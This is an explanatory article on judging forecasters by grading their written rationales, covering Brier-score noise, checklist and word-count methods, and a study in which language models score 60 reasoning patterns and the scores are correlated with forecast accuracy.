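# Grading forecast rationales as a test of long-range forecasting skill

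## Why grade a forecaster's reasoning instead of waiting for the outcome?

Rationale grading is a way to judge forecasters by the explanations they write, without waiting to see whether their forecasts come true. The forecaster gives a probability for a future event and a rationale, which is a written account of how they arrived at the number. A person or a language model then scores the reasoning in the rationale. Much of the method's appeal is that it can be used for long-range questions. Forecasters are normally tested by comparing their forecasts with outcomes, but a forecast about 2050 will have no outcome for more than twenty years.

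Rationales are often only a few dozen words long. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples from a 2019 forecasting tournament, in which many people put probabilities on the same list of questions. The question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September 2019. One entrant wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that type was in 2017. Psychologists call reasoning from the particulars of a case, such as Kim's mood, the inside view, and reasoning from how often similar things happen the outside view. Karvetski and colleagues would bet on the outside-view forecaster over many questions, but they grant that a shrewd reading of an unusual leader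 will sometimes be more accurate than a crude frequency. Even if a grader is generally right to prefer reasoning about past events, that preference can therefore be wrong for a single question like this one.

### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

A forecasting question resolves when its outcome becomes clear and someone can score the forecasts. The time from forecast to resolution is the forecast's horizon. The standard measure of error is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes/no question it is

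Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. Some studies use Brier's original version, which adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and so gives exactly double these numbers.

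Suppose an event has a true probability p and the forecaster gives it a probability of f. The score is (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't, so the average score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term comes from chance in the event itself, and no forecaster can remove it. The second term is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when f equals p, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe.

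Calibration is a related but weaker skill. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Someone who knows that a fifth of a tournament's questions usually resolve "yes" can be well calibrated by answering 20% to every question, even if they can't tell likely events from unlikely ones. A good Brier score requires both skills.

Researchers measure the accuracy of both individual forecasts and forecasters, and the difference matters for nearly every result about rationales. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 55,000 forecasts with rationales. To measure forecast-level accuracy, they took the median of the 11 preceding forecasts on the same question, each from a different person, and subtracted the new forecast's Brier score from the median's. A positive result means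 that the new forecast was more accurate than that median. The subtraction adjusts for question difficulty, since a score of 0.05 is unremarkable on a question that everyone finds easy. To measure forecaster-level accuracy, they compared each person with the others on the same question and averaged the results over a season. Their main forecaster-level tests covered only people with rationales on at least ten questions.

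Luck affects the score on a single forecast far more than it affects a forecaster's average over many questions. Even when 10% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the event happens one time in ten, and the forecast then looks terrible. Averaging removes much of that noise, so any measure of reasoning tends to correlate more strongly with a forecaster's average score than with the score on one forecast.

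### How many outcomes it takes

The noise is larger than most people expect. Suppose Ann and Ben forecast a series of events, each with a true probability of 50%. Ann always says 50% and Ben always says 60%. Ann scores 0.25 on every question. Ben scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it does not, so his average is 0.26, which is 0.01 worse than Ann's. But on any one question, he finishes either 0.09 ahead of her or 0.11 behind. The standard deviation of the gap is 0.10, ten times its average.

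Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.10/√n. A common rough threshold for ruling out luck is two standard errors above zero, and a gap of 0.01 takes 400 questions to reach it. Ben still has the better score 38% of the time after 10 questions, 14% of the time after 100, and about 2% of the time after 400.

Larger errors take fewer questions to detect. When the true chance of each event is 50%, it takes about 100 questions to detect the error of a forecaster who says 70%, and about 1,600 if the forecaster says 55%. These counts assume that the questions are independent. In practice, one war or election can settle a dozen questions at once, so more are needed.

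Tournaments can reach such numbers with effort. Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), the tournament that Karvetski and colleagues analysed in 2026, ran for four seasons between 2011 and 2015 and closed 498 questions, most of which were open for weeks or months. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded it. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe the well-funded way to find talent, which is to recruit thousands of forecasters, pose 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. They add that this fails when questions take many years to resolve.

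A question about 2050 has only one outcome, which will not be known until 2050. Asking 400 questions about that year does not help much, because the wait is just as long and many of the answers will depend on the same few developments. The results will come too late for an organisation that has to make a decision this year, and too late for the forecasters to learn from them and improve.

One alternative to waiting is to trust long-range forecasts from people with good records on short-range questions. This is reasonable, but it assumes that people who forecast well over months also forecast well over decades. It also can't be used to assess newcomers, who have no record.

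### The proposal and what it assumes

Graders can score a rationale now, as a proxy for accuracy, which they can't measure until the question resolves. If a forecaster says 60% because he has misread how often such events happen, a reader may be able to spot the mistake in one rationale, whereas it would take the outcomes of hundreds of questions to reveal it. Grading can also be outcome-blind, meaning that the grader doesn't know how the question resolved, so a lucky guess earns no credit.

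For the proxy to be worth anything on a question about 2050, three premises have to hold.

1. Graders can score reasoning consistently.
2. The scores go with accuracy on questions whose outcomes are known.
3. That link also holds for questions that have not resolved.

Researchers test whether grades are consistent by giving the same rationales to several graders, or to the same grader twice, and measuring how closely the scores agree. The graders usually work from a rubric, a written list of criteria with a scale for each. These tests don't require outcomes, so a researcher could run them now on rationales about 2050. However, high agreement doesn't show that the scores are right, because graders who share a bias toward long or confident prose will also agree with each other.

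Testing whether grades are linked to accuracy requires tournament data, which pairs rationales with forecasts that have since resolved. The researcher correlates grades with Brier scores, preferably at both levels, and checks whether the grades help predict accuracy beyond simpler clues such as the length of the rationale or the forecaster's past record. Any correlation describes people writing under that tournament's conditions, and it may not hold if forecasters learn what the grader rewards and write to match it.

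The last premise is needed to extend the proposal beyond ordinary tournaments, but it has the least evidence of the three. Nobody can test it directly until the long-range questions resolve, and by then the grades will have lost most of their use. For now, researchers can check whether the link between grades and accuracy weakens as horizons stretch from weeks to years, and whether a grading scheme built on one set of questions still works on another. They can also study old forecasts that have come due. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years, a span over which predictability tends to decline.

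### Where the idea came from

Psychologists were scoring the reasoning in texts long before forecasting tournaments existed. From the 1960s they developed integrative complexity, a seven-point scale for how far a writer recognises other points of view and connects them into a conclusion. Philip Tetlock, who worked on the measure in the 1970s, later asked whether styles of thinking predict who forecasts well. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* he contrasted "hedgehogs", who interpret everything through one big theory, with "foxes", who think more flexibly and tentatively. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, on Overcoming Bias, reports that the foxes forecast significantly better. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, many of the experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to the events that happened than they really had, which is a good reason to judge what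 forecasters wrote at the time rather than what they recall.

The IARPA tournaments produced a lot of research on training forecasters, building teams and combining probabilities, but much less on the rationales forecasters wrote. In 2022 Karvetski and colleagues called this gap conspicuous but understandable, because rationales are full of sentence fragments, jargon and digressions. Some practising forecasters similarly complain that forecasting platforms publish a crowd's probability while the sources, base rates and models behind it go mostly unused. Tournament scoring makes this worse, because an entrant with thirty or more questions to answer has little reason to write up any one of them properly.

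Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) extended this work to long-range questions in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. The questions policymakers most care about may take decades to resolve, so they proposed supplementing "gold-standard" scores, based on outcomes, with "silver-standard" scores, based on other forecasters' judgments, including judgments of how insightful an explanation is. Their main tool was to have teams of highly accurate forecasters predict one another's judgments, which gives feedback in days. They also proposed contests in which a rationale earns credit if it moves its readers' forecasts closer to the eventual outcome.

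Karger and colleagues would trust their own silver standard only where it demonstrably reduced noise or bias in the estimates, or helped to predict objective indicators. They also acknowledged that a forecaster can be accurate with a bad theory or wrong with a good one. This is a reason to look past a single outcome, but also a reason not to assume that good reasoning will produce accurate forecasts.

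### Process and outcome accountability

An older debate in organisational psychology concerns much the same choice, between holding people accountable for their results (outcome accountability) and for how they went about the task (process accountability). Most laboratory research favoured process accountability. Researchers had found that people who must answer for results can become anxious, cling to failing investments and think less carefully.

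Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, doubted that these findings would carry over to forecasting, because the laboratory tasks were mostly stable, lasted a single session and had answers the experimenters already knew. In the last season of ACE, they randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to process accountability, outcome accountability or an equal mix of the two, and followed them for ten months and 137 questions. Everyone had the same training in good forecasting practice. The outcome group received accuracy scores. The process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half of the score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half was based on ratings from fellow forecasters, about eleven per rationale, of how useful the rationale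 was and how well it applied the training.

Outcome accountability produced the most accurate forecasts. The outcome group's averaged forecasts scored 0.277 on the doubled version of the Brier score, where lower is better, compared with 0.297 for the mixed group and 0.330 for the process group. The outcome group's lead over the process group grew as the season went on. The process group was better at sharing what it knew. Its rationales led readers to change their forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group's, and about 85% of all such changes were improvements. But changes prompted by the process group's rationales improved accuracy no more than changes prompted by other rationales.

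The experiment is more a warning about the incentives rationale grading creates than a test of whether grades track accuracy. In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the recommended practices more were also more accurate, but the group with the strongest reason to use them came last. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a better process score might have closed the gap. When outcomes arrive within months, it would be odd to ignore them in favour of grades. For a question about 2050, forecasters can't be held accountable for outcomes, so the relevant comparison is between a process score and no score. The study is less informative about that comparison because its group with no accountability, which did worst at 0.411, was recruited separately and had no training.

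Developers of AI forecasters also face a shortage of outcomes, but they can partly get around it by asking a model about events that happened after its training data ends. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, because waiting for events to resolve was too slow for training a language model. They found yes/no questions poorly suited to training, since a model has an even chance of being right with incorrect reasoning. Instead, they turned published news articles into about 50,000 questions with short answers, such as a name or a place. This method provides outcomes only for events that have already happened. For questions running as far as 2028, they could check only whether the model's probabilities were consistent with one another. They left out long-form forecasts because "it is unclear how to grade these".

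## How is a written rationale turned into a score?

The simplest method is to have someone read the rationale and give it one overall score. The Good Judgment Project, the research team that won ACE, did this in the tournament's last season. Its raters worked from CHAMPS KNOW, a checklist that the project had developed to train forecasters. Karvetski and colleagues set out its ten items in their 2022 paper:

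- **C**omparison classes: find similar past cases and work out how often the event happened (the base rate).
- **H**unt for information: look for evidence and share it.
- **A**djust: update the forecast as things change, and explain why.
- **M**odels: explain any mathematical or statistical model behind the forecast.
- **P**ost-mortems: draw lessons from past failures and successes.
- **S**elect: decide which questions deserve time and effort.
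- **K**now the power players: describe who has influence and how they will use it.
- **N**orms and protocols: identify the laws and institutional rules that matter.
- **O**ther perspectives: look for blind spots, such as a revolution or a new technology.
- **W**ildcards: allow for rare events that nobody expects.

The first six items draw on probability theory and research into cognitive biases, and the last four on theories of political behaviour.

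Raters scored each rationale from 1 (useless, applying nothing from the checklist) to 5 (extremely useful, applying the checklist very well). The raters were forecasters who had already answered the same questions, so they knew the subject. They saw the rationale but not the probability that went with it.

This scale combines how useful a rationale is with how much of the checklist it uses, and the two can differ. A forecaster who points out that parliament has already cancelled the vote has written something very useful but used almost nothing from the checklist. Some items, such as post-mortems, will rarely fit in a first rationale on a new question. The scale also doesn't specify how to weigh a good base rate against a good account of the power players, so each rater has to decide that alone.

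Unsurprisingly, raters often disagreed. Karvetski and colleagues (2026) looked at 850 pairs of raters who had scored at least 100 of the same rationales. On average, the two raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.33. Averaging over many raters makes the scores much more reliable. Each rationale had about eleven ratings, and by the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of an average, the average scores from two separate panels of eleven such raters would correlate at about 0.84. However, this requires eleven informed readers for every rationale.

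### Counting words

Software can grade thousands of rationales at almost no cost. Before language models, most of this software counted words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that psychologists use widely, sorts words into categories and gives a text a score from 0 to 100 on each. "Maybe" and "perhaps" count towards tentativeness, "did" and "ago" towards a focus on the past, and "will" and "soon" towards a focus on the future. The program ignores context, so it counts "will" the same way whether a forecaster writes that Kim will test a missile or that nobody knows what Kim will do.

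Another program, AutoIC, estimates integrative complexity, which psychologists once scored by hand on a seven-point scale. Level 1 texts use one-sided, right-or-wrong reasoning. Level 3 texts develop at least two perspectives, level 5 texts connect them explicitly, and level 7 texts explain complex interactions or trade-offs between them. AutoIC also gives separate scores for dialectical complexity, where the perspectives conflict (more uses of "however"), and elaborative complexity, where they support the same conclusion (more uses of "moreover").

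Karvetski and colleagues give two examples from the 2019 question about a North Korean missile launch. One forecaster expected another test because North Korea had tested missiles in May and was not afraid to do it again. AutoIC scored this rationale at 1.5. The other forecaster weighed North Korea's wish for attention, and its past success in getting it with missiles, against the danger of trouble with China, and concluded that a launch was possible but not very likely. AutoIC scored this second rationale at 4.

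No program existed for detecting comparison classes, so the same researchers built one. They chose 100 questions from the 2019 tournament and took two rationales for each, one with a comparison class and one without. Because both came from the same question, the program couldn't use the topic to tell them apart. If most of the comparison classes had come from questions about the price of gold, for example, the program could have learned to treat the word "gold" as a sign of good reasoning. The researchers then trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on how often each common word appeared. The most informative words included "year", "last", "average" and "below". The model estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a new rationale contains a comparison class.

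To check the model, one of the researchers graded more than 300 further rationales by hand, from 0 for no comparison class to 3 for a clear one, without seeing the model's scores. These grades had a correlation of 0.52 with the model's scores, which is good enough to find a tendency across thousands of rationales but too rough to judge a single one. Length is also a problem, because comparison-class use and complexity both had correlations above 0.7 with word count when the researchers averaged each forecaster's scores in the 2019 tournament.

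### Sixty patterns and a model grader

Language models can check a rationale for a pattern described in ordinary English, without a word list or hand-labelled examples. Karvetski and colleagues used this ability to build their Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs), a rubric of 60 reasoning patterns. Each pattern has a name, a one- or two-sentence description, and a prediction about whether it goes with better or worse accuracy. The researchers fixed the patterns and predictions before their main analysis and sorted the patterns into six families afterwards. In the table, a plus sign means they expected the pattern in more accurate forecasts, and a minus sign means they expected it in less accurate ones.

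| Family | Number of patterns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and emotion | 11 | Extreme Confidence (−), Confirmation Bias (−), Inside View (−) |
| Analytical reasoning | 13 | Statistical Reasoning (+), Fermi Breakdown (+), Causal Reasoning (neutral) |
| Alignment and discipline | 10 | Forecast and Rationale Align (+), Timing (+), Adjusting Up (−) |
| Evidential sourcing | 8 | Authority Based (+), News or Data Remote (+), Teaming Disagree (+) |
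| Integrative reasoning and cognitive framing | 13 | Fact Based (+), FOG Based (−), Dialectical Reasoning (+) |
| Attitude and uncertainty management | 5 | Actively Open Minded (+), Guessing (−), Inevitable or Impossible (neutral) |

A Fermi breakdown splits a problem into smaller ones, solves each and combines the answers. FOG stands for "fact-deficient, obfuscating generalities", such as vague claims about what a government intends. Some of the researchers' predictions are debatable. For example, they expected even Source at Face Value, the uncritical use of a source, to be associated with better accuracy, reasoning that some information is better than bare assertion.

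The grader scores each pattern 0 for no evidence, 1 for incomplete or mixed evidence, and 2 for clear evidence. A high score can count against the forecaster, as a 2 on Confirmation Bias does.

The main grader was GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. For each rationale, the researchers sent it a single prompt containing:

1. the forecasting question, the possible answers and the rules for resolving it
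2. the date of the forecast and the probability the forecaster gave
3. the rationale
4. the names and descriptions of all 60 patterns, with the 0–1–2 scale.

The researchers prompted the model for 60 scores and a one-sentence summary of the forecaster's reasoning, without including examples of graded rationales. Scoring all 55,463 rationales cost about $400, or 0.7 cents each. They estimated that Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model from Anthropic, would cost 1.8 cents per rationale.

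The prompt leaves out the outcome, but GPT-4o may have been trained on the outcomes of some questions, since the tournament ended in 2015 and the model's training data runs to October 2023. Checking for this requires newer questions.

The grader also receives the probability, which the Good Judgment Project's raters did not. It needs the probability because some patterns compare the number with the text. Forecast and Rationale Align, for example, requires checking that the forecaster's stated uncertainty matches the probability. As a result, the scores can reflect the forecast as well as the reasoning. If the forecast is 1%, the grader may be more likely to find Extreme Confidence in a mildly worded rationale. None of the six prompt variations the researchers tried removed the probability, so it is hard to know how much of the information in the scores comes from the prose alone.

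### How stable are the scores?

The researchers had a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every rationale again. Across the 60 patterns, the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.65 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.59. Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement statistic is corrected for chance, so it is 0 when two graders agree only as often as they would by luck, and 1 when they always agree. The correction matters because most patterns are absent from most rationales, so two careless graders who gave nearly everything a zero would usually match. The researchers used a version that counts a two-point gap four times as much as a one-point gap.

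The human raters' average kappa on their five-point scale was 0.24. When answers were reduced to two categories, the models agreed 82% of the time (kappa 0.56) and the humans 68.6% (kappa 0.12). The categories were whether a pattern was present at all for the models, and whether a rating was above 3 for the humans. This comparison somewhat favours the models, because they answered narrow questions, such as whether a forecaster cites an opinion poll, while the humans made one broad judgement about usefulness.

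Agreement between the models also varied widely by pattern. The models largely agreed about Statistical Polling, Teaming Agree and Statistical Reasoning, which leave visible traces in the text. On some other patterns, kappa was below 0.2, so the score depends more on which model grades the rationale than on the rationale itself.

Small changes to the prompt had little effect on the scores. When the researchers shuffled the order of the patterns, 89.5% of GPT-4o's scores stayed the same. Dropping the requirement that the model repeat each pattern's name beside its score had the largest effect of the six variations, but 82% of the scores still stayed the same.

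The researchers also had GPT-4o score 500 rationales one pattern at a time, using 60 prompts per rationale. Only 59.6% of the scores matched the originals, and 14% moved the full two points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model, did better, with 75% unchanged.

Some of GPT-4o's new scores were absurd. It found clear evidence of Forecaster Error, a mistake in turning the reasoning into a number, in 473 of the 500 rationales. When given the whole list of patterns, it had found any sign of this one in fewer than 1% of all rationales. It also gave 497 of the 500 a 2 for Forecast and Rationale Misalign. Karvetski and colleagues suggest that the model can better distinguish related patterns when it is given them together, so that with both Align and Misalign it can recognize that a rationale fits only one. Given just one description, GPT-4o seems to have found matches far too readily.

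A pattern's score can therefore depend on which other patterns are in the prompt. If someone kept only ten of the patterns and cut the other fifty, the scores for those ten might change. Adding patterns for a new subject could also change the existing scores, and anyone who does so should test for it.

### From sixty scores to one

The usual way to combine the scores is a weighted sum:

composite score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

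Each x is the score on one pattern, each b is that pattern's weight, and b₀ is a constant. Choosing the weights is the hard part.

One option is to weight every pattern equally, adding points for patterns that theory favours and subtracting points for those it doesn't. This needs no outcomes, so a researcher could apply it today to forecasts about 2050. But it treats a minor habit and a serious error as equally important, and it counts the same thing several times if the rubric has several patterns for it.

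The other option is to fit the weights to past accuracy. Ordinary regression does this by choosing the weights that make the composite scores come as close as possible to the accuracy of forecasts that have already resolved. With dozens of overlapping patterns and noisy outcomes, however, it will also give weight to coincidences. Karvetski and colleagues used a variant called LASSO, short for least absolute shrinkage and selection operator, which chooses the weights that minimise

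sum of squared errors + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + …)

The second term penalizes the total size of the weights, ignoring their signs. A pattern keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit enough to offset the penalty. The other patterns get a weight of exactly zero, and the remaining weights usually shrink. If λ is zero, the result is ordinary regression, and as λ grows, fewer patterns keep a nonzero weight.

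The researchers first dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. Fermi Breakdown was one of them, perhaps because half of the rationales had 35 words or fewer. They put the remaining 50 on a common scale and used LASSO to fit them to forecast-level accuracy, the amount by which a forecast's Brier score beat the median of the forecasts just before it. LASSO kept 19 patterns. The largest weights were 0.023 for Forecast and Rationale Align and −0.019 for Extreme Confidence. Scoring one standard deviation higher on Align, with all other scores unchanged, therefore raises a forecast's predicted lead over that median by 0.023.

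Ordinary regression on the same data gave Extreme Confidence a weight of −0.024 and Source at Face Value a weight of −0.008. LASSO's penalty shrank these to −0.019 and zero.

For forecaster-level accuracy, the researchers averaged each person's pattern scores over a season and fitted a separate set of weights. Align again had the largest weight, at 0.046, followed by Simplification Bias at −0.036 and Timing at 0.032. The best weights differ for single forecasts and for people, so a grading scheme needs to specify which of the two it is for.

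Fitted weights are an unreliable guide to what makes reasoning good. In the forecast-level model, Extreme Confidence has a negative weight and Inevitable or Impossible has a positive one (0.011). Yet the first covers forecasters who say that an event will or won't happen, and the second covers those who call it inevitable or impossible. Because the two patterns overlap so much, each one's weight reflects only what it adds once the other is in the sum. Likewise, a weight of zero may mean only that other patterns already carry the same information.

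A composite can only be tested fairly on outcomes that weren't used to set its weights. At the forecast level, the researchers ensured this by dividing the 368 questions into five groups. They fitted the weights on four groups, used them to score the rationales in the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been scored. Splitting by question matters because many people forecast on each one. If some of a question's rationales had been used for fitting and others for testing, the weights could have reflected something peculiar to that question.

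### A worked example

The 2026 paper's appendix prints the prompt for one short rationale. The question was whether the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme would resume before 1 January 2014. On 20 December 2013, a forecaster gave this a 2% chance. The rationale was that time was running out and that the United States kept insisting on discussing nuclear weapons, which Kim had shown no willingness to do.

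Suppose a second forecaster also says 2%, but gives the dates of several failed attempts to restart the talks, works out how rarely such attempts succeed, and states flatly that the talks will not resume. The table shows scores for both rationales on six of the patterns, based on one reasonable reading of the definitions. The fitted weights are illustrative. Their signs follow the published models, but their sizes are made up, and they apply directly to the 0–1–2 scores.

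| Pattern | First rationale | Second rationale | Equal weight | Illustrative fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and Rationale Align | 2 | 2 | +1 | +0.04 |
| Timing | 2 | 0 | +1 | +0.03 |
| Fact Based | 1 | 2 | +1 | 0 |
| Statistical Reasoning | 0 | 2 | +1 | +0.01 |
| Inside View | 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.03 |
| Extreme Confidence | 0 | 2 | −1 | −0.04 |

The first rationale gets a 2 for Timing because the approaching deadline is part of the argument. It also gets a 2 for Inside View because the forecaster considers only the current dispute and not how earlier efforts to restart the talks turned out.

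With equal weights, the first rationale scores 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 − 2 − 0 = 3 and the second scores 2 + 0 + 2 + 2 − 0 − 2 = 4.

With the fitted weights and a constant of −0.05, the first rationale scores

−0.05 + 2(0.04) + 2(0.03) + 1(0) + 0(0.01) − 2(0.03) − 0(0.04) = 0.03

and the second scores

−0.05 + 2(0.04) + 0(0.03) + 2(0) + 2(0.01) − 0(0.03) − 2(0.04) = −0.03

Now the first forecaster scores higher. These composites are predictions, in Brier points, of how much each forecast will beat the median of the forecasts just before it. The first forecast should do slightly better than that median and the second slightly worse. The pattern scores are the same under both schemes, so the change in ranking comes entirely from the weights.

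One doubtful score can matter as much. The first forecaster never claims to be certain, but a grader who sees the 2% might well give a 1 for Extreme Confidence. That would lower the composite from 0.03 to −0.01, so the grader would expect the forecast to do worse than the median. With the full list, one such disagreement would usually matter less, but the scores for a short rationale often depend on a few phrases.

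### Fitted weights need resolved questions

To use a fitted composite on questions about 2050, a researcher has to fit the weights on questions that have already resolved. Karvetski and colleagues did this over shorter gaps, fitting the weights on one season of ACE and using them unchanged on the next. The score for a forecast about 2050 would be calculated the same way.

But borrowed weights reflect the conditions of the old tournament. Many ACE forecasters worked in teams, and agreeing with a teammate (Teaming Agree) has a positive weight in both published models. Someone writing alone about 2050 can't earn those points, however good their reasoning. Arguments about timing may not carry over either. A lack of time is a strong reason to expect no change when a question closes in eleven days, but a much weaker one when the deadline is decades away.

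Equal weights avoid this problem, but they still depend on past outcomes, because people used evidence from short-range questions to choose which habits to list. The Good Judgment Project refined CHAMPS KNOW over four seasons of forecasting, and the EQM list draws on studies of what accurate forecasters do, including studies of ACE.

A compromise is to use past outcomes to choose which habits count, but not to set their weights. For the habits half of the process score in the ACE accountability experiment, the researchers used LASSO to choose four habits, then weighted them equally. This makes a score less sensitive to chance in the old data, but it ignores real differences in importance. It also still requires a set of resolved questions.

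## Do people who write better-graded rationales forecast more accurately?

People who write better-graded rationales usually forecast more accurately on questions that have resolved. The link is fairly strong when a grader has read many rationales from each forecaster, but weak for single forecasts. Researchers found signs of it by counting words in rationales, several years before they began using language models as graders.

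### Early evidence from word counts

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied 55,099 forecasts with written justifications, made by 2,284 people on Good Judgment Open, a public website for forecasting world events. Users choose their own questions, so the researchers adjusted each Brier score for how well other people did on the same question. They then compared the 500 most accurate forecasters with the 500 least accurate.

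The accurate forecasters wrote more, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks per justification, compared with 47 for the inaccurate forecasters. Their prose was harder to read and less emotional, and it contained more numbers, quotations and expressions of uncertainty. They also wrote more about the past, while the inaccurate forecasters wrote more about the present and future. Phrases such as "based on the" and "it seems unlikely" were associated with accurate forecasters, and "will continue to" and "he will" with inaccurate ones.

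The researchers also trained several models to tell good forecasters from bad ones by their writing. With 200 people from each end of the ranking, the best model classified 77% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. With 1,000 from each end, which includes many middling forecasters, it classified 65% correctly. Even a perfect judge of skill would have made mistakes, because most people had made only about ten forecasts with justifications, and luck affected the rankings.

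In one test, the models were given only the first justification each person had written, which is close to judging a newcomer. Of the 100 people ranked highest by BERT, an early language model, 67 were in the more accurate half of forecasters. When people were ranked by their Brier score on that same first forecast, 62 of the top 100 were in that half. One justification was about as informative as one outcome, and it was available before the question resolved, but neither reveals much about a person's skill.

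Zong and colleagues then tested whether the text of forecasts can be used to tell one person's good forecasts from their bad ones. They collected 16,044 notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted companies' earnings per share, and compared each error with the same analyst's usual error, so a model couldn't succeed just by recognising the better analysts. Models that used the full wording of the notes classified forecasts correctly as good or bad 59% to 71% of the time on companies and years that were not in their training data.

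Some of this success may come from spotting unpredictable companies rather than weak reasoning. The researchers divided each error by the company's actual earnings, so forecasts for companies that earned almost nothing look very inaccurate. One analyst predicted that Olin Corporation would earn $1.63 a share, but it lost one cent a share, so the error was 164 times the actual figure. Notes with inaccurate forecasts also contained more negative words, as one would expect if many of them were about companies in trouble.

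On Good Judgment Open, the better forecasters expressed more uncertainty, but in the analysts' notes, the more accurate forecasts expressed less. The researchers suggested that good forecasters may be more tentative in general, while everyone is more often right when they feel sure, but they had only 19 analysts to test this on. If they are right, a grader who rewards hedging would pick out the better forecasters but favor less accurate forecasts.

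In 2022, Karvetski and colleagues tested measures with more theory behind them, including their comparison-class detector and AutoIC's complexity scores. They averaged each person's scores and correlated the averages with accuracy. Among 485 forecasters in the 2019 tournament, the correlation was 0.18 for comparison classes and 0.20 for dialectical complexity, compared with 0.12 for word count. In ACE, where each of the 1,948 records covered one forecaster over one season, the correlations were higher, at 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for dialectical complexity. Simple word categories were less dependable. Tentative language correlated with accuracy at 0.17 in the 2019 tournament but only 0.03 in ACE.

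In ACE's last season, forecasters could also tick a box to report that they had used a comparison class. These reports had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the detector's scores of written rationales in the same season.

Justifications can also improve a crowd's forecast. Kotamraju and Blanco (2021), in *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*, trained a neural network to combine Good Judgment Open forecasts into a single yes-or-no forecast for each day a question was open. The network was right on 78.8% of days using the probabilities alone, 79.4% with the text of the question added, and 81.3% with the justifications added as well. But in the last quarter of the time a question was open, when the crowd knew more, a simple weighted vote was right more often than the network (88.2% of days compared with 84.7%).

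They also read 400 justifications by hand, half from correct forecasts and half from wrong ones. They found no logical argument in 62.5% of the justifications for wrong forecasts and 47.5% of those for correct ones. The sample came from days on which the network was wrong, so these figures may not be typical. Still, they suggest that a grader will often misjudge a single forecast, because many people are right without giving a logical argument.

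### The test on 55,463 rationales

The first of the four studies that Karvetski and colleagues published in 2026 tested these older methods against their EQMs. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in March 2025, before scoring the full dataset. ACE forecasters had written 424,764 rationales, many of them stock phrases ("Affirming prior forecast" appears more than 37,000 times). The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes/no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463.

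They used LASSO to build one composite score from the EQMs and another from more than 100 older measures, including the LIWC categories, AutoIC scores and comparison-class detector. They fitted and tested both composites in the same way. The table shows each composite's correlation with accuracy.

| Accuracy measure | Sample | EQM composite | Older measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast, compared with the median of those just before it | 55,463 forecasts | 0.19 | 0.06 |
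| A forecaster's average over a season, compared with others on the same questions | 1,770 forecaster-seasons | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Suppose you picked two forecasts at random and guessed that the one with the higher grade was more accurate. If grades and accuracy both followed bell curves, you would be right about 56% of the time with a correlation of 0.19. If you compared two forecasters instead, you would be right about 67% of the time with a correlation of 0.51. For the older measures, the figures would be about 52% for forecasts and 63% for forecasters.

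The result changed little when the researchers used a different grader or statistical model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro did the grading, the correlations were 0.15 for forecasts and 0.54 for forecasters. Replacing LASSO with a more flexible model raised the correlation for forecasts graded by GPT-4o to 0.22.

However, the comparison with older methods was not quite like for like, because GPT-4o was given the forecaster's probability as well as the rationale, while the older programs used the rationale alone. The probability may predict accuracy by itself, since bold forecasts get very bad Brier scores when they are wrong. A baseline composite fitted to the probability alone would show how much the prose adds to the grader's predictions.

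### Which patterns mattered

Rationales with concrete, factual reasoning and attention to the deadline tended to accompany more accurate forecasts and to come from more accurate forecasters. The same was true of rationales that matched the stated probability. Patterns associated with both less accurate forecasts and less accurate forecasters included Gut Based, Simplification Bias, Confirmation Bias, Extreme Confidence and FOG Based. None of the analytical reasoning patterns correlated negatively with either measure of accuracy.

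Seven EQMs each correlated more strongly with forecaster-level accuracy than the best older measure, the comparison-class detector, which had a correlation of 0.28. At the forecast level, 13 EQMs each correlated more strongly with accuracy than the best older measure, LIWC's count of negations, which had a correlation of 0.03.

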